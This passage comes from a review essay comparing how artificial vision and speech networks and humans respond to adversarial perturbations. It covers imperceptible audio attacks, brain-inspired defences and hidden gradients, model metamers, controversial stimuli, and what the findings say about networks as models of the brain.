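Other attacks start with clear speech and add a faint sound that makes a speech recognition system output different words. People tend to still hear the original words. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners chose among ten command words and identified 92% of the altered clips correctly, compared with 93.5% of the unaltered ones. They never chose the word the system output. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people could still transcribe the original sentences, and in the vast majority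 of cases they heard none of the attacker's words.

People can often still hear these changes. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips designed to hide the attack and still work when played in a room, compared with 6% of the clean clips. In the 2023 test, people rated 82% of the originals as clean, but only 36% of the clips from the least noticeable attack.

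Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, hid their changes better by using masking, the tendency of a loud sound to cover quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. At every moment and pitch, they kept the perturbation at least 12 decibels below the level at which a standard model of hearing predicts people could detect it, or at most about a quarter of the amplitude at that level. This limit matches human hearing much more closely than an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm matches human vision.

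In tests on four networks that remove background noise from speech, adversarial perturbations could make all four produce gibberish. Audio and multimedia experts generally could not tell the altered input from the original, though this varied between listeners and clips. The perturbations also did not transfer between networks, so it would be surprising if they had affected people.

A newer test used quiet speech instead of an optimised perturbation. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added misleading speech to videos and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes sound and images together, questions about them. Sixteen people reported whether they noticed and understood the added speech.

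| Volume of the added speech | People noticed it | People understood every word | Attack succeeded on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

At the lowest volume, people mostly missed the added speech, and it had little effect on the model, raising the attack's success rate by 3.6 points. The listeners reported only what they noticed, so their reports don't show whether the quiet speech would have changed their answers to the questions.

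The same gap affects most of the listening tests. They show that people still recognise the original words, but they could easily miss a weak bias towards the attacker's words. A more sensitive test would copy the omelette experiment by playing two altered versions of the same word and asking which sounds more like a different word. It should also use perturbations from robust networks, which in vision affected people far more than those from standard networks. There is some reason to expect the same in hearing, since *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found that people generally recognise synthetic sounds better when researchers match them to natural ones using a robust network.

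## What happens when features of the brain are built into artificial networks

If brains are less sensitive to small perturbations than standard networks, some feature of brains must be responsible, and adding it to a network should make the network less sensitive too. Researchers have tried adding a simulated visual cortex, random variation in responses, eye-like sampling and several other features. They know these networks' weights, so they can test them with white-box attacks. Most of the networks resist at least one attack better than standard networks do, but the gains are usually much smaller than those from adversarial training, and one gain disappears under a stronger attack.

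### Defences that only hide the gradient

The conference defences broken in 2018 showed that a network can survive an attack just because its gradient is hidden. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But some pixel values lie close to the border between two levels, and changing those can still alter the network's answer. An attacker can look for such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing.

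*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine of those conference defences and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), besides rounding, a defence can hide its gradient by adding randomness, so that the gradient differs every time the attacker computes it, or by repeating a calculation many times, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Both methods matter for brain-like networks because neurons are noisy and many brain circuits feed back on themselves.

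Attackers deal with randomness by averaging. If z stands for the random values that the network draws, each step of the attack uses

(1/k) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(x + δ; zⱼ), y)

with k fresh draws. Ten draws reduce the noise in the gradient by a factor of √10, or about 3. Researchers also look for warning signs, such as an attack that gets no stronger when it takes more steps. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five usual signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on a hidden gradient. They add that this is often the main source of robustness in defences based on noise.

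### A simulated primary visual cortex

The best-known brain-inspired defence grew out of a correlation between how well networks predict neural responses in the primary visual cortex (V1) and how robust they are. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons, and how accurate each network was under weak white-box attacks. The correlation was 0.85, and still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks, which predicted V1 best.

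The researchers then replaced the first layers of three standard networks with a fixed model of V1. Its filters respond to stripes of particular orientations, widths and sizes, drawn at random from the distributions found in real V1 neurons. Half of the units imitate simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of a stripe, and half imitate complex cells, which are less sensitive to it. The model adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response's mean, as in the spike counts of real neurons. The average response to a picture is 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of about √0.324 = 0.57, which is larger than the response. Later layers can still recognise objects because they combine the responses of about 1.6 million units.

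This made all three networks more accurate under white-box attacks and only slightly less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. The advantage was clearest at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, where the original networks' accuracy fell almost to chance. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points when averaged over attacks and ordinary distortions such as noise and blur.

These budgets are very small. A change of 1/255 is a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit, and the weaker attacks allowed only 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The results therefore show that the V1 model protects against very faint perturbations, but they do not show that it makes a network as stable as a person seems to be.

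The tests for hidden gradients were fairly thorough. The attack averaged ten gradients per step, and it grew stronger with more steps and larger budgets, eventually reducing accuracy to 0%. The most informative test switched the noise off during the attack. Much of the gain remained, so the noise can't have worked only by disrupting the attack. Training with noise had apparently led the later layers to rely on more stable patterns, just as noise lowered the weight on the fine feature in the earlier two-feature example.

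Later work suggests that the details of V1 matter for robustness. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), drawing the filters' properties evenly from a range instead of from the biological distributions reduced robustness to ordinary distortions by a relative 8.72%. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for fine detail makes the network more vulnerable to white-box attacks but better at recognising blurred pictures.

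### Random variation in vision and hearing

Noise accounts for much of the V1 model's effect, but it gives a standard network less protection when researchers add it to that network's filters. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) investigated how noise protects a network. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish a network's noisy responses to repeated presentations of one picture from its responses to perturbed versions of that picture. The smaller the perturbation, the more the two sets of responses overlapped. A faint perturbation moves the response no further than the noise does, so the later layers have already learned to tolerate changes of that size.

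Adversarially trained networks achieve stability differently from the noisy network. Their responses to all the perturbed versions of a picture stay in a compact cluster from layer to layer. In the noisy network, these responses spread out, but so do the responses to the unaltered picture.

Noise also made a network that recognizes spoken words more robust. The researchers trained the network to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, out of 793 possible words. Its first stage imitates the inner ear, and they added noise to the output of that stage. A moderate amount of noise gave the best protection. With it, the network was only slightly less accurate than an adversarially trained one under an attack that averaged eight gradients per step. Adding noise only during training also improved robustness significantly, and keeping it on during the attack improved it further.

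Too much noise also makes the responses to different categories overlap. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean pictures fell as the noise increased. A brain that relied on noise for stability would therefore also lose accuracy, unless it could average over enough neurons.

### Copying the statistics or responses of real neurons

Nassar and colleagues tested whether the 1/n decay of response variance that Stringer and colleagues found in mice makes a network robust. They added a penalty to the training loss that depends on how far the variance λₙ of each component is from its target γₙ, which is proportional to 1/n. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty is the sum over n, from the tenth component on, of

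(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)

The second term adds a penalty when the variance decays too slowly. With this penalty, a network with one hidden layer classified handwritten digits significantly better under both a one-step and a 40-step attack.

In networks with three hidden layers, the effect of the decay depended on the architecture. Imposing it on all three layers made a fully connected network more robust, but imposing it on the last layer alone had no effect. In a convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough to improve robustness. Nassar and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This protected the networks better than the decay did, even though their variance did not follow 1/n, so a network can be robust without the decay.

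The paper acknowledges that its networks are far weaker than the best defences. The experiments used digits to isolate the effect of the decay, so it is unclear how much the decay would help with photographs. The paper reports no specific test for hidden gradients.

Another approach is to train a network to respond as real neurons do. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) did this with macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, and report that the network then resisted attacks better and matched human behaviour more closely. Copying IT may have limits as a defence, however, because single IT sites are no less sensitive to small perturbations than the units of a robust network.

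Greater robustness doesn't reliably make a network more like the brain, either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque IT and V4, an earlier area of the ventral stream. The adversarially trained networks were no more similar to these areas than standard networks were, although they had become much less similar to the standard networks. In the V1 study, by contrast, adversarially trained networks were the best match. The two studies used different measures as well as different areas, so the disagreement may come from the measures rather than from a difference between the areas.

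### Eye-like sampling, feedback and the retina

The eye samples a scene densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely towards the edges. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gave a standard network pictures sampled in this way around different fixation points. The study tested this and another mechanism from primate vision against many versions of projected gradient descent. For ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, the gains ranged from about 0% to 30% depending on the attack. Sampling doesn't seem to explain why people resist perturbations made for networks. Veerabadran and colleagues found that imitating it in the attacked network didn't reliably make the perturbations work better on people, as it should have if sampling were the reason for their resistance.

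Feedback, which standard networks lack, is another feature that might make them more robust. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) compares four brain-inspired designs, including a network with feedback. But repeated processing can hide a gradient, so these networks need especially careful testing. Recurrent connections alone are also not enough. CORnet-S, one of the three networks that received the V1 model, already had them, but without the V1 model the stronger attacks reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

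A recent experiment with the retina shows how a hidden gradient can mislead researchers. Neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina exchange current through channels called gap junctions. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of such cells, one per pixel. The voltage Vᵢ of each cell follows

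c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E) + g · Σⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here c is the cell's capacity to store charge, the term with g_L is a leak that pulls the voltage towards a resting value E, and Iᵢ is the current produced by light. The middle term, with coupling strength g, pulls each cell's voltage towards those of its neighbours j, which smooths out isolated changes. The simulation ran for 300 milliseconds per picture, and the peak voltages formed a new picture for an ordinary network to classify.

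The researchers tested three networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, using attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, which lets each pixel change by about 8 levels out of 255. The networks classified 44% to 68% of the attacked pictures correctly with the retina model, compared with about 10% with simpler filters such as JPEG compression. Training with random black and white pixels raised these scores to between 69% and 85%. Two of the three networks then scored higher than the best robust network in Bunzel's survey, which reached 75% on the colour pictures under attacks of about the same size.

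But the attacker had computed the perturbations without accounting for the retina model. Yue and colleagues then rewrote the model as a network with 600 steps so the gradient could pass through it. Both of their attacks then succeeded, and the advantage disappeared. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

They suggest that this could still protect a real visual system, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. However, a weak point can exist even if it is hard to find. An attacker needs to know how the retina works, but does not need feedback from the cortex to the retina. Hiding the gradient would reduce the effect that researchers measure in a brain, but not V(ε), the largest effect that a perturbation of size ε could have.

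### Learning from noise, blur and immature sight

Human vision may be robust because of people's experience rather than the structure of their brains. Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that it is robust because people often have to recognise things despite noise, blur or partial concealment. If so, networks trained on similar pictures should become more robust and more like people. Blur may be particularly useful, since it removes local texture but preserves overall shape.

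This plausibly explains robustness to ordinary distortions, but an adversarial search looks for the worst possible change, which a person may never encounter by chance. Networks often have one kind of robustness without the other. In the 2020 comparison by Dapello and colleagues, a network trained with difficult noise and pictures in altered styles did best on ordinary distortions but gained almost nothing under white-box attacks. The adversarially trained network resisted attacks best but did poorly on ordinary distortions.

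The theorem of Ford and colleagues helps explain why better performance in noise gives so little protection. Its bound on the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls, so a network can make far fewer mistakes on noisy pictures while the nearest mistakes remain extremely close to the original picture.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gathered measurements of how human visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25, then altered a network's training pictures to match. In their main version, each pass through the training data represented two months of life. Early pictures were blurred and nearly colourless. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, a program also split each picture into wave patterns and removed those too weak to see at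 that age. The tests used ordinary sharp pictures.

When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, this network classified it by shape 83% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard network and about 96% for adults. It was also about twice as accurate as the standard network under strong noise, blur and weather effects. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the standard network, but the attack's budget was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. Lu and colleagues also report gains against "black-box attacks", but these attacks added random noise without searching for a weak point.

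They report no specific test for hidden gradients, but the risk seems low because they altered only the training pictures and attacked an ordinary ResNet-50. Improving contrast sensitivity contributed more to the network's robustness than improving sharpness or colour. Shuffling the order of the simulated ages weakened the network's preference for shape, but that test did not measure robustness to attacks.

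*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* uses a similar sequence, with videos that become sharper and more colourful. It also reports more robust object recognition, but it tests distorted pictures and shape perception and does not search for adversarial perturbations.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The table compares the main results for images with those of the billion-parameter robust network of Wang and colleagues. The perturbation budgets are ℓ∞ norms in levels out of 255. The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different images and attacks.

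| Added feature or training | Budget | Result under attack | Evidence on hidden gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with noise | 1 | Clear gain where standard networks are near chance | Much of the gain remains without noise during the attack |
| Eye-like sampling | Up to 5 | Gain of about 0% to 30% | Many versions of the attack tested |
| Coupled retinal cells | About 8 | 44% to 68% correct | Gain disappears when the gradient includes the retina model |
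| Developmental sequence | 0.26 | 39% correct, up from 11% | No specific test, but no added stage to hide the gradient |
| Adversarial training | 4 | 71% correct | Tested with AutoAttack |

Adversarial training is the strongest defence against attacks on photographs. Lu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also did better than theirs under white-box attacks, although their own networks took less than a quarter of the computing time to train and did better on most ordinary distortions. Noise in the hearing network came closest to matching adversarial training, but only on one task and against one kind of attack.

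Adversarial training has no known counterpart in biology. A brain would have to work out which small change to a scene would mislead it most, then learn from the changed scene. Ordinary experience includes noise and blur, but not changes chosen to exploit a particular brain's weak points. If brains are as robust as the best networks, they must have become robust in some other way.

Brains may combine several features that help only a little on their own. In the V1 experiments, noise and biological filters together gave more protection than the sum of their separate effects. However, nobody has yet combined such features into a network that is as robust on photographs as an adversarially trained one.

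### What the experiments can show about brains

Adding a feature of the brain to an artificial network can show that the feature is enough to produce some robustness in that network, but not that brains rely on it for robustness. Noise and adversarial training both make networks more stable, but they arrange the networks' internal responses differently. A brain could be stable because of either mechanism, or because of one that nobody has tried in a network.

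Brains may also have these features for other reasons. Noise in the cortex could be just a by-product of amplification, and Tatsukawa and Teramae explain the 1/n decay without appealing to robustness. Either feature might still make a brain more stable, but finding it in a brain isn't evidence that it does.

A failed experiment is also inconclusive, because a feature that has little effect in one network may have a larger effect when combined with other features, as noise does with V1 filters.

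Researchers would need to compare brains with and without a feature to find out whether brains depend on it. Children born with cataracts might allow such a comparison for early visual experience. Lu and colleagues note that some have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an object fit together, even after surgery, probably because they missed part of normal visual development. If that development protects people against small perturbations, these patients should be more easily misled by them than other people.

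## Whether robust networks and people draw the same category boundaries

Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable close to the photographs it learns from, but doesn't determine its answers further away. The largest perturbation usually used in training on ImageNet is less than a twentieth of the distance between two typical photographs, so most of the path from a photograph of a lion to one of a truck lies outside the region that the training protects. A network's answer and a person's both change from "lion" to "truck" somewhere along that path, but nothing in the training makes them change at the same point. A network could therefore be as stable as a person and still put many images in a different category.

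Perturbations generated with robust networks strongly affect people and monkeys' neurons, but a partial overlap between the networks and primate vision would be enough to produce these effects. To find out how far the overlap extends, researchers have built images that networks and people will classify differently if their category boundaries differ.

### Images that a network treats as the same

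Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce the same response at some stage of processing. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour, for example. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for artificial networks. They recorded how one layer responded to a photograph x, then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to minimise

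‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where h is the layer's response and x′ is the new image. Later layers receive nothing but this response, so they also respond to both images in the same way, and the network gives both the same label. Ilyas and colleagues built their training images in a similar way.

If a network is insensitive only to the differences that people ignore when they name an object, people should be able to name the object in x′. Feather and colleagues did not require the two images to look identical, because people notice many details that are irrelevant to an object's category. In each experiment, about 20 people chose among 16 categories, so guesses would be correct about 6% of the time.

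People recognised the metamers of early layers, which look much like the original photograph. For later layers, accuracy fell, nearly to chance at the last ones, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including five that had learned from larger datasets. Neither training a network without category labels nor training it to rely less on texture made much difference at the last layers. The same failure occurred with two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

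Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in both vision and hearing. All five robust vision networks produced more recognisable metamers than standard networks did, while training with random perturbations of the same size brought no such benefit. In hearing, training with adversarial changes to the sound wave helped less than training with adversarial changes to the output of the simulated inner ear. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers of every robust network less well than natural images or sounds. The 16-option test also makes the vision networks look better than they are, because people can often rule out some categories even when an image is badly distorted.

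In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, adversarial training targets excessive sensitivity, whereas metamers that are unrecognisable to people reveal excessive invariance, and reducing one need not reduce the other. Among 25 robust vision networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (correlation 0.31), although 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

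Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, resisted attacks about equally well. One had a simulated primary visual cortex as its first stage, and the other smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution. People recognised the smoothing network's metamers far more often than the other network's, mainly those from its middle layers.

Other networks usually couldn't classify a standard network's late metamers either, and the ones they did classify correctly tended to be those that people recognised. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences that affect other networks and people, and adversarial training removes part of this idiosyncrasy. People might have idiosyncrasies too, so a metamer computed on one person's brain might look like noise to other people, but nobody can compute one. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the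 gap between networks and people, because changes in training and design reduced networks' idiosyncrasies, so recognition doesn't depend on having them. This is a reason to think that people could recognise things without such idiosyncrasies, but it doesn't show that they do.

A metamer that looks like noise is also weak evidence of where the boundary between two categories lies, because standard classifiers aren't trained to report that an image contains no object. Testing category boundaries requires images in which people see objects.

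### Letting people decide between two networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed searching for images that two networks classify differently. In its simplest form, the search looks for an image x that maximises

min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)}

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to category a, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that network B gives to a different category b. The score is high only if both networks are confident. People then say what they see.

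Controversial stimuli, which two networks classify differently, avoid the dispute over whether a large perturbation has changed which animal an image shows. These stimuli need no original label, because the two networks cannot both match people's judgments. Both can be wrong, though, and Kriegeskorte says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that this is the usual outcome.

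Golan and colleagues compared nine models on handwritten digits and seven on CIFAR-10. The models that best predicted people's judgements had learned what images of each category look like, as well as or instead of how to tell the categories apart. On CIFAR-10, two robust networks ranked next, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as the best model. No model predicted a person's judgements as well as other people did. When the search paired a robust network with a standard one, people tended to agree with the robust one. The images it produced for pairs of robust networks often looked like nothing recognizable.

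### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues wanted controversial images that people could recognise, so they searched the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Each search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, two of which set the mixture of the two chosen categories. Each round tried 22 candidates and moved towards the ones that divided the two classifiers most sharply. The search does not compute gradients, so hiding a classifier's gradient would not protect it.

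The four classifiers were robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two based on self-attention, which form six pairs. The eight categories, including lions, golden retrievers, race cars and container ships, give 56 ways to assign a different category to each member of a pair. Three images for each combination of network pair and category assignment made 1,008 in total. Such images were not hard to find, as eight searches per combination produced all but 17 of them.

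Sixty people took part online, and ten judged each image. They chose between the two categories without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Nobody told them that each label came from a different network.

| Prediction of a participant's choices | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to set that network against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
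| Majority of the other nine people | The same | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made using two of the other three networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another participant | All | 81.3% |

Unclear pictures don't explain the low scores in the first row. When all ten people chose the same category, the four networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 93% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, scoring 0.10 and 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

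### What selecting the images does to the scores

Average agreement across the four networks has to be about 50% on these images, however good the networks are. Two of the networks classify each image differently, so whichever category a person picks, one agrees and the other doesn't. Similarly, two students who each answer 98% of an exam's true-or-false questions correctly would average 50% on the questions where their answers differ.

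But the selection did not force each network to score 50%. A network that drew its boundaries where people do would have won its contests with the other three. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose answers followed one network's predictions but varied as much as real answers do. That network agreed with the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. With real participants, none of the six contests had a clear winner.

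The experiment therefore shows that none of the four networks has the same category boundaries as people, and that each misclassifies some images that people find clear. It doesn't show how common such images are. Presumably, networks and people would almost always agree on ordinary photographs of lions and container ships.

The 17 further networks are a fairer test, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or choose the images. Their agreement with participants ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, and averaged 14 percentage points below the agreement between two participants (95% confidence interval 12 to 16). Ordinary differences of opinion can't explain this gap, because they also lower the agreement between two participants, so any one of these networks would have been an unusual participant in the experiment.

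Some of the selection effect remains even here, because an image that misleads one robust network is probably more likely than average to mislead another, just as transfer attacks often work between similar networks. The gap would probably be smaller on images chosen without reference to any network. But a search aimed at each of the 17 networks would probably lower its agreement with people further, as it did for the original four. People may also have weak points that only a search aimed at one person's brain would find, so the experiment compares partially attacked networks with people who were not attacked.

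Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% across the 17 networks, but the more robust networks agreed with people no more than the others did. The sample is small, and all 17 networks come from research on the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The experiment did not include the networks that Gaziv and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget, whose perturbations had strong effects on people, so it can't show whether those networks' category boundaries are closer to people's.

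Adversarial training can still make a network a better model of people, even if the network falls well short of matching them. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study of human hearing by Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere that used sounds on which robust and standard networks disagree. The robust networks predicted activity in auditory cortex substantially better than the standard ones.

One proposed remedy is to train classifiers to learn what each category looks like, as the best models in the 2019 comparison did. Reznik and colleagues point to later evidence that classifiers built from text-to-image generators make errors similar to people's. But *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring or shrinking the test images also makes other models' errors much more like people's. It suggests that the results of Imagen, one such generator, may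 come from the loss of fine detail rather than from learning to generate images.

### Whether more accurate networks match primates better

For years, networks that classified photographs more accurately also predicted activity in the visual cortex better, which suggested that better engineering would produce better models of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend has reversed. On a public benchmark of recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. They found a similar reversal when they compared hundreds of networks with a second set of IT recordings. In that comparison, a 2023 network that surpassed human accuracy predicted neural activity no better than a small network from 2019.

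Their third comparison tested whether people and networks use the same parts of a picture to recognise it. People marked the parts that mattered in an online game, and the researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. An adversarially trained network came closest, accounting for about half of the variation in people's marks. More accurate networks did worse, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. This result favours adversarial training, but the researchers identified the important pixels from each network's gradient, which is what adversarial training changes most directly. The advantage may not extend to other kinds of similarity.

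*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, by Qian, Geisler and Wei, compares category boundaries more directly. For two categories, such as boats and cars, the researchers found the direction in a network's or a monkey's responses that best separates the two categories. An image's position along this direction shows how boat-like or car-like it is for that network or monkey. They then correlated the images' positions between two such observers, one category at a time, and corrected for noise. The correlation is high if the boats that look most like cars to one observer also look most like cars to the other, even if both classify every boat correctly.

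The neural data came from areas V4 and IT of two macaques that saw 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

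Among the 43 standard networks, the more accurate ones matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match. The robust networks resembled one another more than the two monkeys did. In the experiment on people, the 17 robust networks agreed with one another on only 67.2% of images, but Reznik and colleagues had selected those images to divide robust networks, and the monkeys' pictures were not selected that way. The figure of 0.57 comes from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons recorded in each.

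In a much larger comparison, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people and found no reversal. The match between networks and recordings levelled off as the networks and their training data grew, but kept rising slowly with accuracy. Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and match was 0.67.

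One of the eight sets contains the recordings that Qian and colleagues used. In that set, the correlation between accuracy and match in IT was 0.83, the opposite of their result.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two methods measure different things. Gokce and colleagues measured how well a network's features predict each neuron's whole response, including any information about position, size or texture. Qian and colleagues kept only the direction that separates two categories. A network could get better at predicting the whole response while using the information differently to tell a boat from a car.

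The choice of networks also matters. Gokce and colleagues included many weak ones, some trained on only a few hundred images, and even their 40% threshold admits networks below the 70% at which Linsley and colleagues saw the trend reverse. A rise below 70% could hide a small fall above it.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that as networks grew larger, their match to human object recognition kept improving after their match to neurons had stopped improving. The studies agree that higher accuracy no longer brings much improvement in the match to neurons, but given this behavioural result, it is too strong to say that better classifiers are becoming worse models of primate vision in general.

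Adversarial training also has no consistent effect on how well networks match neural responses. The one adversarially trained network that Gokce and colleagues tested matched them better than its standard version did, unlike the robust networks in the comparison by Qian and colleagues. Its advantage over the other models was clearest on recordings dominated by early visual areas, which come well before the stage at which the brain distinguishes object categories such as lions and trucks.

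A more direct approach is to train on human data. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people had marked. They report that these networks predicted IT responses better and that their sensitivity to adversarial attacks became more like people's. Nobody has yet tested these networks on images designed to make their classifications differ from one another.

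## What the comparison says about the claim that artificial networks mimic brains

Artificial networks' sensitivity to adversarial perturbations is strong evidence against some versions of the claim that they mimic brains, but is barely relevant to others. Researchers who disagree about the claim often mean different things by it.

### Four meanings of "mimic"

A network could mimic human vision by making the same judgements. It would name the objects that people name, and its mistakes would fall on the same pictures as theirs. Overall accuracy can't show this. If two observers each get 90% of pictures right, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even when their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers correct for this with a measure called error consistency,

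κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

where c is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on distorted and otherwise unusual pictures. Even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other.

A network could also have the same internal representations as the brain, so that pictures producing similar activity in one produce similar activity in the other. A stronger claim is that it shares the brain's mechanism, meaning that it reaches its answers through the same causal steps. The weakest claim is that it predicts people's answers or neurons' responses well enough to be useful, whatever happens inside it.

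Wichmann and Geirhos draw a related distinction between tools, statistical models and mechanistic models. Scientists use a tool, such as linear regression, to get something else done. A statistical model gives the right output for each input, while a mechanistic model also explains how the input causes the output, typically with components that vision science has already established. Wichmann and Geirhos regard deep networks as excellent tools but at best statistical models of vision, because nobody can yet explain decisions that depend on millions of connections. Gur (2023) goes further in *There is a fundamental, unbridgeable gap between DNNs and the visual cortex*, arguing that the units of deep neural networks (DNNs) have almost nothing in common with neurons.

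Responses to perturbed pictures are limited evidence about how a system works. As Wichmann and Geirhos point out, engineers can turn a network with feedback into an equivalent one without it by giving every time step its own layers. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same adversarial perturbations, even though only one reuses its units. Identical responses to a perturbed picture therefore don't show that two systems work in the same way, and different responses show only that they differ somehow, perhaps just in what they have learned.

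### The argument against mimicry

The argument from adversarial perturbations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good model of human vision makes mistakes on the pictures that mislead people, and on no others.
2. Artificial networks make mistakes on pictures that don't mislead people.
3. Therefore, artificial networks are not good models of human vision.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that adversarial images reveal a profound difference between human and network recognition. Wichmann and Geirhos draw a similar conclusion.

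The second premise is well supported for standard networks. Tiny perturbations change their answers on almost any photograph, while people still name the original object. Experiments on people give only a lower bound on their sensitivity, but this doesn't affect the premise, because the network is still wrong about a picture that people get right. It matters only for the further claim that people are more stable than networks. The premise also holds for the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, although the evidence there comes from new images made by a generator, not faint changes to photographs.

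The first premise is harder to defend. Taken literally, it requires a model and a person to agree perfectly, and Ford and colleagues' theorem about errors in noise implies that near-perfect agreement isn't enough. The theorem applies to any set of pictures, including those on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on one in a million photographs with added noise of norm 30. Half of the noisy photographs then lie within 0.37 of a disagreement, a change far too small to see. One person would fail this test as a model of another if their settled answers differed that often. With a good enough search for the nearest disagreement, any imperfect model would therefore fail, however good it was.

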